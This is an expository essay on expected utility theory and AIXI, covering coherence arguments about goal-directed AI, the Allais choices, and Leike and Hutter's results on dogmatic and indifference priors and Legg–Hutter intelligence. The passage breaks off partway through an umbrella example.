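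Suppose an agent likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries. The proof starts constructing the utility function by giving the apple utility 1 and the cherry utility 0. By continuity, some gamble between an apple and a cherry is exactly as good to the agent as a certain banana. If that gamble has a 0.6 chance of the apple, the banana has utility 0.6. By independence, replacing a banana with this gamble in any lottery leaves the lottery equally good to the agent. An even chance of a banana or a cherry becomes a 0.3 chance of an apple, and 0.3 is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

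According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because an agent may have no view about how some pairs of options compare. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill these gaps without violating the other axioms.

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still rank the outcomes in any order. The axioms restrict how its preferences between lotteries fit together, and when no chance is involved, they require little more than transitivity. They also apply to every possible pair of lotteries, most of which the agent will never face.

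### Shah's argument

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this freedom to answer an argument about advanced AI that he found in Eliezer Yudkowsky's work. Richard Ngo sets out the argument Shah was answering in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). An agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy axioms like the four above. The argument is that incoherent agents do things that are plainly wasteful by their own standards, and strong optimisation should remove waste that is easy to detect, so very capable agents should look coherent to people. Many people further concluded that such agents will pursue goals, and will be dangerous if the goals are even slightly wrong.

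Shah denied that this further conclusion follows. His argument is short:

1. Any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function over histories.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. Therefore, the fact that an agent maximises expected utility does not imply that it is goal-directed.

For the first premise, Shah used a function that gives one point for every action that matches the agent's policy. This works if the interaction never ends, as he assumed, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the policy's first action ends the interaction, while another action prolongs it for a hundred steps. Deviating once loses one point but makes 99 more available, so the agent will deviate. The policy-matching utility $u_\pi$ avoids this problem if ending the interaction counts as death.

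Shah supported the second premise with examples, such as a robot that twitches and an agent that always chooses the option labelled "A". He left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes it to mean roughly that an agent behaves similarly across situations and gathers resources. The twitching robot does neither, yet nobody can exploit it because it has no apparent preferences.

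Shah argued that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it might contain an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many outcomes, even if none of this knowledge affected its movements. He agreed that nobody would build such a machine, but that conclusion depends on facts about the people who build machines, not on a theorem about preferences.

The argument is valid, and the proofs for AIXI support its first premise. Its conclusion is modest. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, and he objected only to deriving this from the axioms.

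### Replies from Kosoy and Grace

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical models of learning agents, reviewed Shah's post and agreed with its main claim that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not imply goal-directed behaviour. But she doubted that Yudkowsky had claimed otherwise. She read him as saying that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right way to model it. Shah's argument does not address that claim.

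She also disputed what she took to be Shah's lesson, that people would do best to build AI without goals. Kosoy regards goal-directed agents as the main source of danger from AI but also the most direct protection against it. Defending the world against a hostile system would take elaborate long-term plans, and the ability to make such plans is almost what goal-directedness means. She concluded that the axioms are too weak for studying goals and that researchers should look for better assumptions. Shah answered that he did not believe people should do without goal-directed systems, though he might have thought so when he wrote the post.

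Grace replies that Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies, but the practical issue is what it makes more likely. A consideration can make some behaviours more likely than others without excluding any of them. She adds that an agent is not coherent merely because an observer can find a utility function that fits it, since coherence depends on the preferences the agent actually has.

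Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the morning classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence of purchases above all others. But if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these two aims differently from one purchase to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

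Grace expects such changes to make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing an exact sequence of trades for its own sake. It will also waste less, and so pursue what it wants more effectively.

It is unclear how strong this pressure is. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace lists conditions that must hold for it to change an agent without outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences. The possible losses must be large enough to matter, and the agent must respond to them by becoming more consistent. It might instead infer that losing money is good, since each trade that led to the loss looked good. Humans have been under such pressure for a very long time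 and are still inconsistent.

Grace's reply also requires preferences to be something inside the agent, separate from its behaviour. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other cannot agree on where to go. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. This is a good reason to look inside an agent, and it gives Shah's critics a better argument than the theorem does. But it does not help defend AIXI, because AIXI maximises expected utility by definition and so has no inconsistency to repair. A version of AIXI that values a particular series of twitches will keep producing them.

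### A cycle of preferences

Coherence arguments have the most force against an agent whose preferences form a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader sells it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then the original apple for the banana and a penny. The agent now has the same fruit and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the exchanges.

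Suppose an agent chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No utility function over fruits fits these choices, because the apple would need a higher utility than itself. The agent violates transitivity and loses money as a result.

If the outcomes are instead trading histories, keeping an apple and getting it back after three trades are different outcomes, and the agent may prefer the second. A utility function that assigns 1 to histories containing all three trades and 0 to all others makes every payment worthwhile. The trader still gains three cents, but the agent gets the trades it wanted. Grace points out that people also pay to end up where they started whenever they buy a flight to Paris and then a flight home.

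Ngo describes a similar trip, in which a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, he has apparently paid $150 to end up where he started, but if they are whole courses of events, he may have wanted the trip itself.

Ngo gives reasons against allowing only states as outcomes, although doing so would be convenient. Some ordinary goals concern a course of events. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in the last year may contain no record of whether this happened. A pianist may want to play a whole piece, not just play the last note while falsely believing that he has played the rest.

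Defining utility over states also rules out fewer choices than it seems to. The returning traveller is older, remembers the journey and may be sunburnt, so strictly speaking he never comes back to the state he left. People ignore such differences because they think them unimportant, but the axioms don't require an agent to do so. Calling the traveller inconsistent therefore requires a judgement from outside the theory about which differences matter.

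### The Allais choices

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published a famous problem for expected utility theory, and the same judgement settles it. The problem consists of a choice between lotteries A and B and a choice between lotteries C and D.

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
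| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Many people choose A over B, since A is certain, and D over C, since the chances are nearly equal and D's prize is much larger. Let winning nothing have utility 0. Choosing A then requires

$$u(\$1\text{m})>0.89\,u(\$1\text{m})+0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}),$$

which means that $5 million must be worth less than 1.1 times as much as $1 million. Choosing D over C requires $0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})>0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})$, so $5 million must be worth more than 1.1 times as much. No utility function over money satisfies both conditions, and the theory rules this pair of choices out.

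But the two choices happen at different times. If the utility of money may vary with time, the larger prize can have 1.05 times the utility of the smaller one on Monday and five times its utility on Tuesday. A person who chooses A on Monday and D on Tuesday is then consistent. If utility can vary over time without limit, any series of choices between different guaranteed amounts of money is consistent, as long as each choice is made at a different moment.

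The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, like Weirich (1986) and Dreier (1996) before him, describes another way to reconcile these choices with expected utility theory, which is to distinguish between outcomes that involve the same amount of money. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be much worse than getting nothing in a gamble that one would probably have lost anyway. If so, B's one per cent chance of nothing is a serious drawback, while D's ninety per cent chance is an ordinary disappointment. This is a plausible account of what people care about and a better explanation than a sudden change of taste on Tuesday, though the theory permits both.

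### The exact condition for a single choice

Suppose an agent makes one choice among finitely many lotteries with known probabilities over a fixed, finite set of outcomes. An option is uniquely best under some utility function if and only if its lottery is not a mixture of the other options' lotteries.

Suppose three actions turn on a light with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the only outcomes are that the light is on or off. An agent that prefers the light on should take the first action, and one that prefers it off should take the third. If the agent does not care, all three tie. No utility over the light makes the middle action the only best one. The reason is that tossing a fair coin between the other two actions also turns on the light half the time:

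$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1=0.5.$$

The middle action's expected utility is therefore the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed both. The same argument applies to any option whose lottery is a mixture of the others.

The converse has a geometric proof. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the outcomes, and the mixtures of the other options fill the smallest convex shape containing those options. If an option lies outside that shape, a straight line separates it from the shape, and the direction perpendicular to the line gives utilities that favour the option over all the others. With more outcomes, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

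For example, suppose the middle action leaves the light on with probability 0.5, off with probability 0.3 and flickering with probability 0.2, while the other two actions never make it flicker. The middle lottery is no longer a mixture of the other two, and an agent that values only flickering would choose it.

Changes of taste do not get around the condition, although they did get around the Allais problem. *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) studies agents whose utility function varies at random. Its theorem requires that such an agent choose a lottery with probability zero if it is a mixture of other available lotteries. An agent might want the light on today and off tomorrow, but it would have no reason to take the middle action on either day.

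An agent that nevertheless takes the middle action every time may be indifferent to the light, may not believe the stated probabilities, or may care about something else, such as pressing the middle button. If the outcome includes which button was pressed, only the middle action can produce "on after pressing the middle button". The middle lottery is then not a mixture of the other two, and some utility function makes it uniquely best.

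This happens with AIXI because a history records the agent's actions, so two different actions at the same point always lead to different histories. Every action therefore satisfies the condition. Only policies that choose at random fail it, since each is a mixture of deterministic policies.

The condition extends to several choices at once if the agent settles its choices before it learns which one it will face. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person faces the first or the second Allais choice. Planning to take A and D gives a 0.45 chance of nothing, a 0.5 chance of $1 million and a 0.05 chance of $5 million. Planning to take B and C gives the same chances. Someone who would pay a dollar to have A rather than B, and a dollar to have D rather than C, therefore pays a dollar without improving their chances. Border (1992) proved more generally, in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance,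 and the expected utility hypothesis*, that a rule for making choices either fits expected utility or, for some probabilities of facing the various choices, is worse from the outset than another rule.

### When only the final state has value

Long sequences of decisions can also conflict with expected utility theory if utility depends only on the final outcome. John Wentworth illustrates this with a theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. At each step, the current state of the world and the agent's action fully determine the next state. The process stops after a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has value.

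Suppose the states are three rooms, and the agent can move from any room to any other at each step. Its policy is to stay wherever it is. If this policy is optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall, because an agent in the kitchen could move to the hall but stays. The hall must also be worth at least as much as the kitchen, because an agent in the hall stays there too. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so staying put is optimal only if all three rooms have the same value, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

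The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state $s$ at step $t$ is the highest value that the agent can reach from it,

$$V_t(s)=\max_{s'}V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $s'$ runs over the states that the agent can move to from $s$. Suppose that two states both allow a move to $x$ or to $y$, and that the policy goes to $x$ from one of them and to $y$ from the other. If the policy is optimal, $x$ and $y$ must have the same value. The final states that the policy reaches from $x$ and from $y$ must then also have the same value. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, only uniform values make the policy optimal. If it does not, Wentworth shows that some non-uniform values do.

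The theorem doesn't assume a trader who exploits the agent, and it also extends to nearly optimal policies. But it requires knowing what the agent would do from states it never visits. An observer who sees only a single run, in which the agent stays in the kitchen, can still suppose that the agent likes the kitchen best.

Wentworth calls the result a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent does not know which state it is in. The proof also assumes that earlier steps have no value. If the agent can receive rewards along the way, one can reward whatever the policy does at each step by enough to outweigh everything later, which makes every policy optimal again. Wentworth concludes that coherence is a nontrivial requirement for agents that act now to influence something distant. A commenter objected that one can still choose which distant features count,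 and that with enough freedom in this choice any system will appear to be optimising something.

We can use that freedom to define AIXI's final state as the complete history, including every action. Two agents with different histories can then never reach the same final state. The theorem's inconsistencies arise only when two states lead to the same pair of options, so none can occur here, and the theorem rules out no deterministic policy.

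## How the prior can dictate behaviour

The triviality proofs depend on choosing a utility function to fit the behaviour. Standard AIXI doesn't allow this choice, because the reward is part of the percept. But someone must still choose the universal machine, which determines the weights in the mixture. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice of weights can make AIXI follow almost any policy without changing the reward.

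### Moving weight to one environment

The weights in AIXI's mixture must meet only three conditions: every environment in the class has a positive weight, the weights sum to at most 1, and a program can approximate them from below. AIXI therefore never excludes an environment in the class in advance, but one environment may have nearly all the weight.

Leike and Hutter's proofs rely on a short lemma. Let $\xi$ be a universal mixture, let $\rho$ be any environment in the class, and let $q$ and $q'$ be positive fractions that add up to at most 1. Then

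$$\xi'=q\,\xi+q'\rho$$

is also a universal mixture. Every environment keeps a share $q$ of its old weight, which is still positive, and $\rho$ receives an extra $q'$.

A machine with such weights can run $\rho$ when a program begins with a certain short code, and pass the rest of the program to the old machine when it begins with a different code. If $q$ is 1/16, the code for the old machine is 4 bits long, so every old program still runs but is 4 bits longer.

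### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy $\pi$, we can define an environment $\nu$ that produces each percept with the same probability as the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 at that step and every later step, whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter call this permanent zero reward "hell".

The environment $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class. Since $\pi$ is computable, a program can check whether each action agrees with it, and a program can also approximate $\xi$ from below. The lemma therefore applies, and for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 the mixture

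$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

is universal. Its weights form a dogmatic prior, which is a universal prior that gives high weight to zero reward forever after any departure from a chosen policy.

The theorem applies to any history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. If the expected reward of $\pi$ from that point on under the old mixture is above $\varepsilon$ ($V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon$), then $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action for AIXI with the mixture $\xi'$.

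The proof begins with what the agent learns from following $\pi$, which is nothing about whether $\nu$ is true. Along such a history, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the percepts exactly the same probability, so $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$. Bayes' rule then gives $\nu$ the weight

$$\frac{\frac12\,\xi(h)}{\frac12\,\xi(h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

and leaves $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. Neither figure depends on $h$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two weights start at 0.5 and 0.05. If the old mixture gave the observed percepts a probability of 0.001, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by 0.001, and their ratio is still ten to one. After normalisation, $\nu$ has a weight of 0.909 and $\xi$ a weight of 0.091, and these weights remain the same for as long as the agent follows $\pi$.

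Next, compare the values of staying with $\pi$ and leaving it. An agent that stays gets the same expected reward in $\nu$ as in $\xi$, so the value of staying is

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi'}(h)=V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon.$$

If the agent takes any other action $b$, it gets nothing in $\nu$. In $\xi$ it gets at most 1, since no reward is higher than that. The value of leaving is therefore

$$V^{*}_{\xi'}(hb)\le\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

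Staying is worth more than $\varepsilon$ and leaving is worth less, which completes the proof.

Suppose a robot is in a room with a closed door, and $\pi$ is the policy of never opening it. The robot expects an average reward of 0.2 from staying, and the old mixture gives opening the door a value of 0.8. With the old weights, AIXI would open the door. With the dogmatic prior and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the value of opening the door is only 0.091 × 0.8, or about 0.07, so the robot stays. It would stay even if the old mixture had given opening the door the maximum value of 1, because the new value would still be only 0.091.

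The robot's predictions about the room may be very accurate. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value while it follows that policy. The robot learns what rewards it gets in the room and is wrong only about what would happen if it opened the door, which it never does.

### Which policies a dogmatic prior can enforce

The theorem requires $\pi$ to be computable and its expected reward to stay above $\varepsilon$. The policy must also be deterministic, as Leike states explicitly in his later version of the theorem.

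The condition on reward concerns the reward the old mixture predicts, which can differ from what the true environment gives, but this difference disappears over time. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and $\pi$ keeps earning rewards in it at a steady rate. The estimates $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ are never zero and approach the true value, so they always stay above some positive number. If $\varepsilon$ is below that number, AIXI follows $\pi$ forever.

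Leike and Hutter give several examples. In a game with several levers, AIXI may keep pulling any lever that sometimes gives reward. In a world with a loop of states, it may go round the loop forever if the loop gives some reward. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, $\pi$ could be a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and the rest wrongly. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for $\pi$ then gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half right.

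The prediction example fails if the agent cares only about the next reward. Such an agent eventually learns when $\pi$ predicts wrongly. At those steps it expects almost no reward from following $\pi$, so the prospect of zero reward no longer deters it from deviating. It then predicts the other bit and receives a reward, which proves that $\nu$ is false.

AIXI may also abandon a policy that yields no reward. Once the policy's estimated value falls below $\varepsilon$, the agent would lose little by deviating, and the theorem no longer applies. A smaller $\varepsilon$ postpones this but gives the old mixture less weight.

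The original proof relies on AIXI's environment class containing its own mixture $\xi$, because $\nu$ has to imitate $\xi$. Many smaller classes don't contain their own mixture. Leike's later proof instead constructs an imitation of each environment that behaves identically until the agent departs from $\pi$, then gives reward 0 forever. It moves a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its imitation. The comparison of values is then almost the same as before, with weights of 0.9 on the imitations and 0.1 on the originals when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Bayesian agents with much narrower beliefs than AIXI's can therefore also have dogmatic priors, if their class contains the imitations.

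### Finite lifetimes

With a finite lifetime, both conditions on $\pi$ disappear, and every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some universal mixture.

An agent that lives for $m$ steps can meet only finitely many histories, because the sets of actions and percepts are finite. A program can store the policy's action for each history in a table, so every policy for such an agent is computable. The expected reward $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is positive after each of these histories as long as some reward still counts, because the mixture contains an environment that produces the percepts in $h$ and then gives reward 1 at every step. Since there are finitely many of these positive values, one of them is the smallest, and if $\varepsilon$ is below it, the theorem applies at every step of the agent's life.

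When the interaction is endless but rewards are discounted, the same argument applies to the early steps, which carry nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter show that for every computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal mixture with which AIXI's value stays within that margin of the policy's value in every environment, even an uncomputable one. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 0.01, for example, the mixture only needs to control AIXI's actions for the first 44 steps.

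### A prior that makes every policy optimal

Leike and Hutter's other construction, the indifference prior, applies only to agents with a finite lifetime. It makes all policies tie.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the lifetime is $m$ steps. Let $U$ be the original universal machine. On the new machine, every program begins with $m$ extra bits $s_1,\dots,s_m$, and the rest is a program for $U$. At step $k$, the new machine passes the agent's action to $U$ unchanged if $s_k$ is 0, and swaps it for the other action if $s_k$ is 1. The new machine is still universal, since any program for $U$ behaves the same when $m$ zeros are put in front of it.

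Suppose the agent's lifetime is one step, and on the original machine action 0 has a value of 0.7 and action 1 has a value of 0.2. On the new machine, half the weight belongs to programs that swap the actions, so each action has a value of $0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 0.2=0.45$.

With two steps, there are four possible pairs of extra bits. If the agent takes the actions 01, the original machine receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, depending on the extra bits. If the agent takes 11, it receives 11, 10, 01 or 00. These are the same four sequences with the same weights, so the agent's choice makes no difference. In general,

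$$\xi'(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=2^{-m}\sum_{s}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,s),$$

where $s$ runs over all sequences of $m$ actions. The right-hand side does not contain the agent's actions. Every policy has the value that tossing a coin at each step would have on the original machine.

The agent gains nothing by working out from its percepts which of its actions the machine has swapped, because the extra bit for one step carries no information about the bits for later steps. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. If there are more than two actions, the machine can number them and shift the chosen action's number by a random amount, wrapping around after the last.

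The construction depends on knowing $m$. If the agent lives longer than $m$ steps, its later actions reach the original machine unchanged, and the proof no longer works.

### How far the bad machines are from ordinary ones

One might try to exclude such machines by requiring the chosen machine to be close to a familiar one. Leike and Hutter measure closeness by the length of the translator in the invariance theorem, which they call a compiler. They give upper bounds on this length for both constructions.

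| Prior | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $m$ | $K(U)+K(m)$ + a constant |
| Dogmatic | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant |

Here $U$ is the ordinary machine, and $K(U)$ is the length of its own shortest description on itself.

For an indifference prior over a lifetime of a million steps, the compiler on the bad machine takes a million bits. No program on that machine is shorter than a million bits, which is a good reason to call the machine unnatural.

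For a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bad machine can simulate the ordinary one with about 4 extra bits. That difference can determine every action AIXI takes, whereas in sequence prediction it raises the limit on the number of mistakes by only 4. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 holds the agent to much worse policies but increases the number of extra bits to only about 10.

The compiler in the other direction has to contain the policy, so a dogmatic prior for a complicated policy needs a long compiler, but "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. A limit on compiler length in both directions would therefore exclude some dogmatic priors but admit those for simple policies, unless the limit were so strict that it also excluded many harmless machines.

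Leike and Hutter still think both machines should count as unnatural, but they acknowledge that measuring closeness only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. Someone who began with the dogmatic machine would find the ordinary one just as close to it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that any class of machines with good properties for induction must not allow arbitrary weights, but attempts to find a natural machine have failed.

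Compiler lengths can also fail to reflect a difference at all. Hutter designed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, to follow only programs that come with a proof that they never overstate the reward they will obtain. Leike constructs a machine on which no program has such a proof. Before it runs a program, this machine spends some time looking for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a promised value of 2, which no policy can achieve.

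If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine produces the same outputs as the original, so the compiler takes 0 extra bits. But a proof that a program's reward estimates were accurate would prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore finds no program to follow and takes no action. AIXI does not rely on proofs, so this machine leaves its behaviour unchanged.

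According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because their theorems hold for every universal machine. But some universal machines make AIXI dogmatic, so no theorem about all universal machines can guarantee that AIXI will explore or collect much reward.

The proofs do not show that a machine someone might actually choose would have such effects. Small experiments show a milder dependence on starting assumptions. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran approximations of AIXI in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75, but it looked like any empty tile. The penalty was 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall.

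In one version, the agent knew the layout of the maze and was uncertain only about where the reward tile was. Once it found the tile, it had nothing left to learn and stayed there. In the other, the agent was also uncertain about the walls, the number of reward tiles and how often they gave reward. It sometimes left a reward tile to look for a better one. It explored more of the maze and performed significantly better on average over 50 runs, even though it began with less information. The two agents considered different sets of environments, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the weights.

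### Every policy is Pareto optimal

If the choice of weights can make AIXI behave badly, one might look for a sense of "optimal" that does not use weights, such as Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, whatever its prior.

Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Suppose, for contradiction, that some policy $\sigma$ does at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then disagree after some history $h'$ that both could produce, at a step $k$ when some reward still counts, because otherwise they would earn the same rewards.

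We can define an environment $\mu$ that first produces the percepts in $h'$, whatever the agent does. From step $k$ on, it gives a constant reward of 1 if the agent took action $\pi(h')$ at step $k$, and 0 otherwise.

Both policies reach step $k$ with the same rewards. After that, $\pi$ receives 1 at every step and $\sigma$ receives nothing, so their values differ by

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}-V^{\sigma}_{\mu}=\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0.$$

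With $\gamma=0.9$ and a first disagreement at step 10, the difference is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. So $\sigma$ does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$, which contradicts the assumption that $\sigma$ does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment. No such policy can exist, so $\pi$ is Pareto optimal.

The environment $\mu$ is always in AIXI's class, even if $\pi$ is uncomputable, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. The environment needs only finitely many internal states, so the proof also works for much smaller classes. Leike extended the result to policies that choose at random. If $\pi$ is more likely than $\sigma$ to take some action after a given history, an environment that rewards this action gives $\pi$ the higher value.

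A policy that always does nothing is Pareto optimal, and so is one that tries to earn as little reward as possible. Each does well in some strange environment, and under Pareto optimality, an advantage in many ordinary environments cannot outweigh a loss in one strange one.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Comparing gains in some environments with losses in others requires weights. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that uses them. They described intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

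$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w_{\nu}V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi},$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$ and the values are those at the start of the interaction. (The original version uses a smaller class of environments and no explicit discounting.)

AIXI maximises this quantity, so by definition it gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. Hutter called a policy with the highest score balanced Pareto optimal.

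With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. An agent that minimises reward gets the lowest score. Minimising reward is no easier than maximising it, because replacing each reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns one task into the other.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score near the minimum on the intelligence measure $\Upsilon_\xi$ when its prior differs from the one used in the measure, even though it maximises expected reward under its own prior. A computable policy can get as close as desired to the lowest possible score by storing the lowest-scoring policy's actions for enough steps in a table. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow this computable policy until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

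We can also keep the agent fixed and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left, and consider an environment that pays 0 forever after that first action and 1 forever after any other. A new prior can give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among all environments in proportion to their old weights. This prior is still universal, but AIXI with its old prior now scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts by going right scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

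A similar change makes doing nothing nearly the most intelligent policy. Leike and Hutter derive this from the dogmatic prior. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for doing nothing has the highest score under that prior, and an agent that does nothing scores almost as high. The mixing lemma gives a more direct example. An environment can give a reward of 1 at every step until the agent does something, and 0 forever afterwards. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 in the prior, doing nothing scores at least 0.999.

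These rankings contradict one another, yet each follows from a universal prior. Calling AIXI the most intelligent agent is therefore informative only if there is a reason to prefer one machine over the others. Legg and Hutter's appeal to Ockham's razor does not provide that reason, because "simple" means having a short program on whichever machine one has chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Ockham's razor to justify their definition.

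Hutter wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike argues that his own results seriously challenge this claim and make AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of prior. In their joint paper, Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard.

### Choosing the utility or choosing the prior

The utility construction and the dogmatic prior can each make a chosen policy the only optimal one, the first by changing the agent's utility function and the second by changing its prior.

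| | Policy-matching utility | Dogmatic prior | Indifference prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The universal mixture | The reward and the discounting | The reward and a finite lifetime |
| Varied | The utility function | The weights in the mixture | The weights in the mixture |
| Policies covered in an endless interaction | Every deterministic policy | Computable deterministic policies, while their expected reward exceeds $\varepsilon$ | None |
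| Policies covered in a finite lifetime | Every deterministic policy | Every deterministic policy | Every policy, including randomising ones |
| Is the chosen policy the only optimal one? | Yes | Yes, where the theorem applies | No, all policies tie |

In both constructions, someone has to write the chosen policy $\pi$ into the agent. The policy-matching utility contains $\pi$ in its formula, and the dogmatic prior contains it in the program for one heavily weighted environment. Because the prior needs a program that contains $\pi$, $\pi$ must be computable when the interaction never ends.

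In an endless interaction, most policies are not uniquely optimal on any universal machine. Each machine has a finite description, so one can list all the machines as a first, a second, a third and so on. Each machine makes at most one policy uniquely optimal, and there are too many policies to list in this way. Utility functions do not need a finite description, and there is one for every policy.

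The two constructions also differ in what happens after a mistake. Suppose a fault causes the robot to open the door once. With the policy-matching utility $u_\pi$, it goes back to following $\pi$ whatever it finds outside. With the dogmatic prior, it behaves from then on like AIXI with the old weights. A reward outside proves that $\nu$ is false. If the robot receives none, it may believe in $\nu$ more strongly than before, but in $\nu$ every action is now worth 0, so only the old mixture affects its choice.

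## Many beliefs and utilities fit the same behaviour

A robot that never opens the door of its room may expect zero reward forever if it leaves, or it may value following its policy as an end in itself. An observer who sees it stay in the room cannot tell which. This is an example of underdetermination, a different problem from triviality.

A model of agents can be treated as a function that takes a belief and a utility function and returns a behaviour. The model is trivial if every behaviour comes from some pair of belief and utility function (the function is surjective), and underdetermined if different pairs can produce the same behaviour (the function is not injective).

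A model can be trivial without being underdetermined. Suppose an agent moves left or right three times. An observer knows the agent's beliefs and knows that its utility function rewards exactly one of the eight possible sequences, but not which one. The agent might produce any of the eight, so the model rules out no sequence. But each sequence fits only one of the utility functions, so the observer can identify the agent's goal after three moves.

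A model can also be underdetermined without being trivial. Suppose a woman bets on tomorrow's weather, maximises expected utility, and prefers more money to less whether it rains or not. She will never choose a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry over one that pays £2 if it rains and £1 if it stays dry, so the model excludes some behaviour. But if she chooses a bet that pays £1 only if it rains over one that pays £1 only if it stays dry, she may think rain is more likely than dry weather, or she may need money more when it rains.

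AIXI with an unrestricted utility function has both problems.

### Exchanging probability for utility

Suppose one man thinks that rain has a probability of 0.2, and another thinks that it has a probability of 0.5. Each decides whether to take an umbrella, with these utilities:

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First man's probabilities** | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Take the umbrella | 10 | 6 | 6.8 |
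| Leave it at home | 0 | 8 | 6.4 |
| **Second man's probabilities** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
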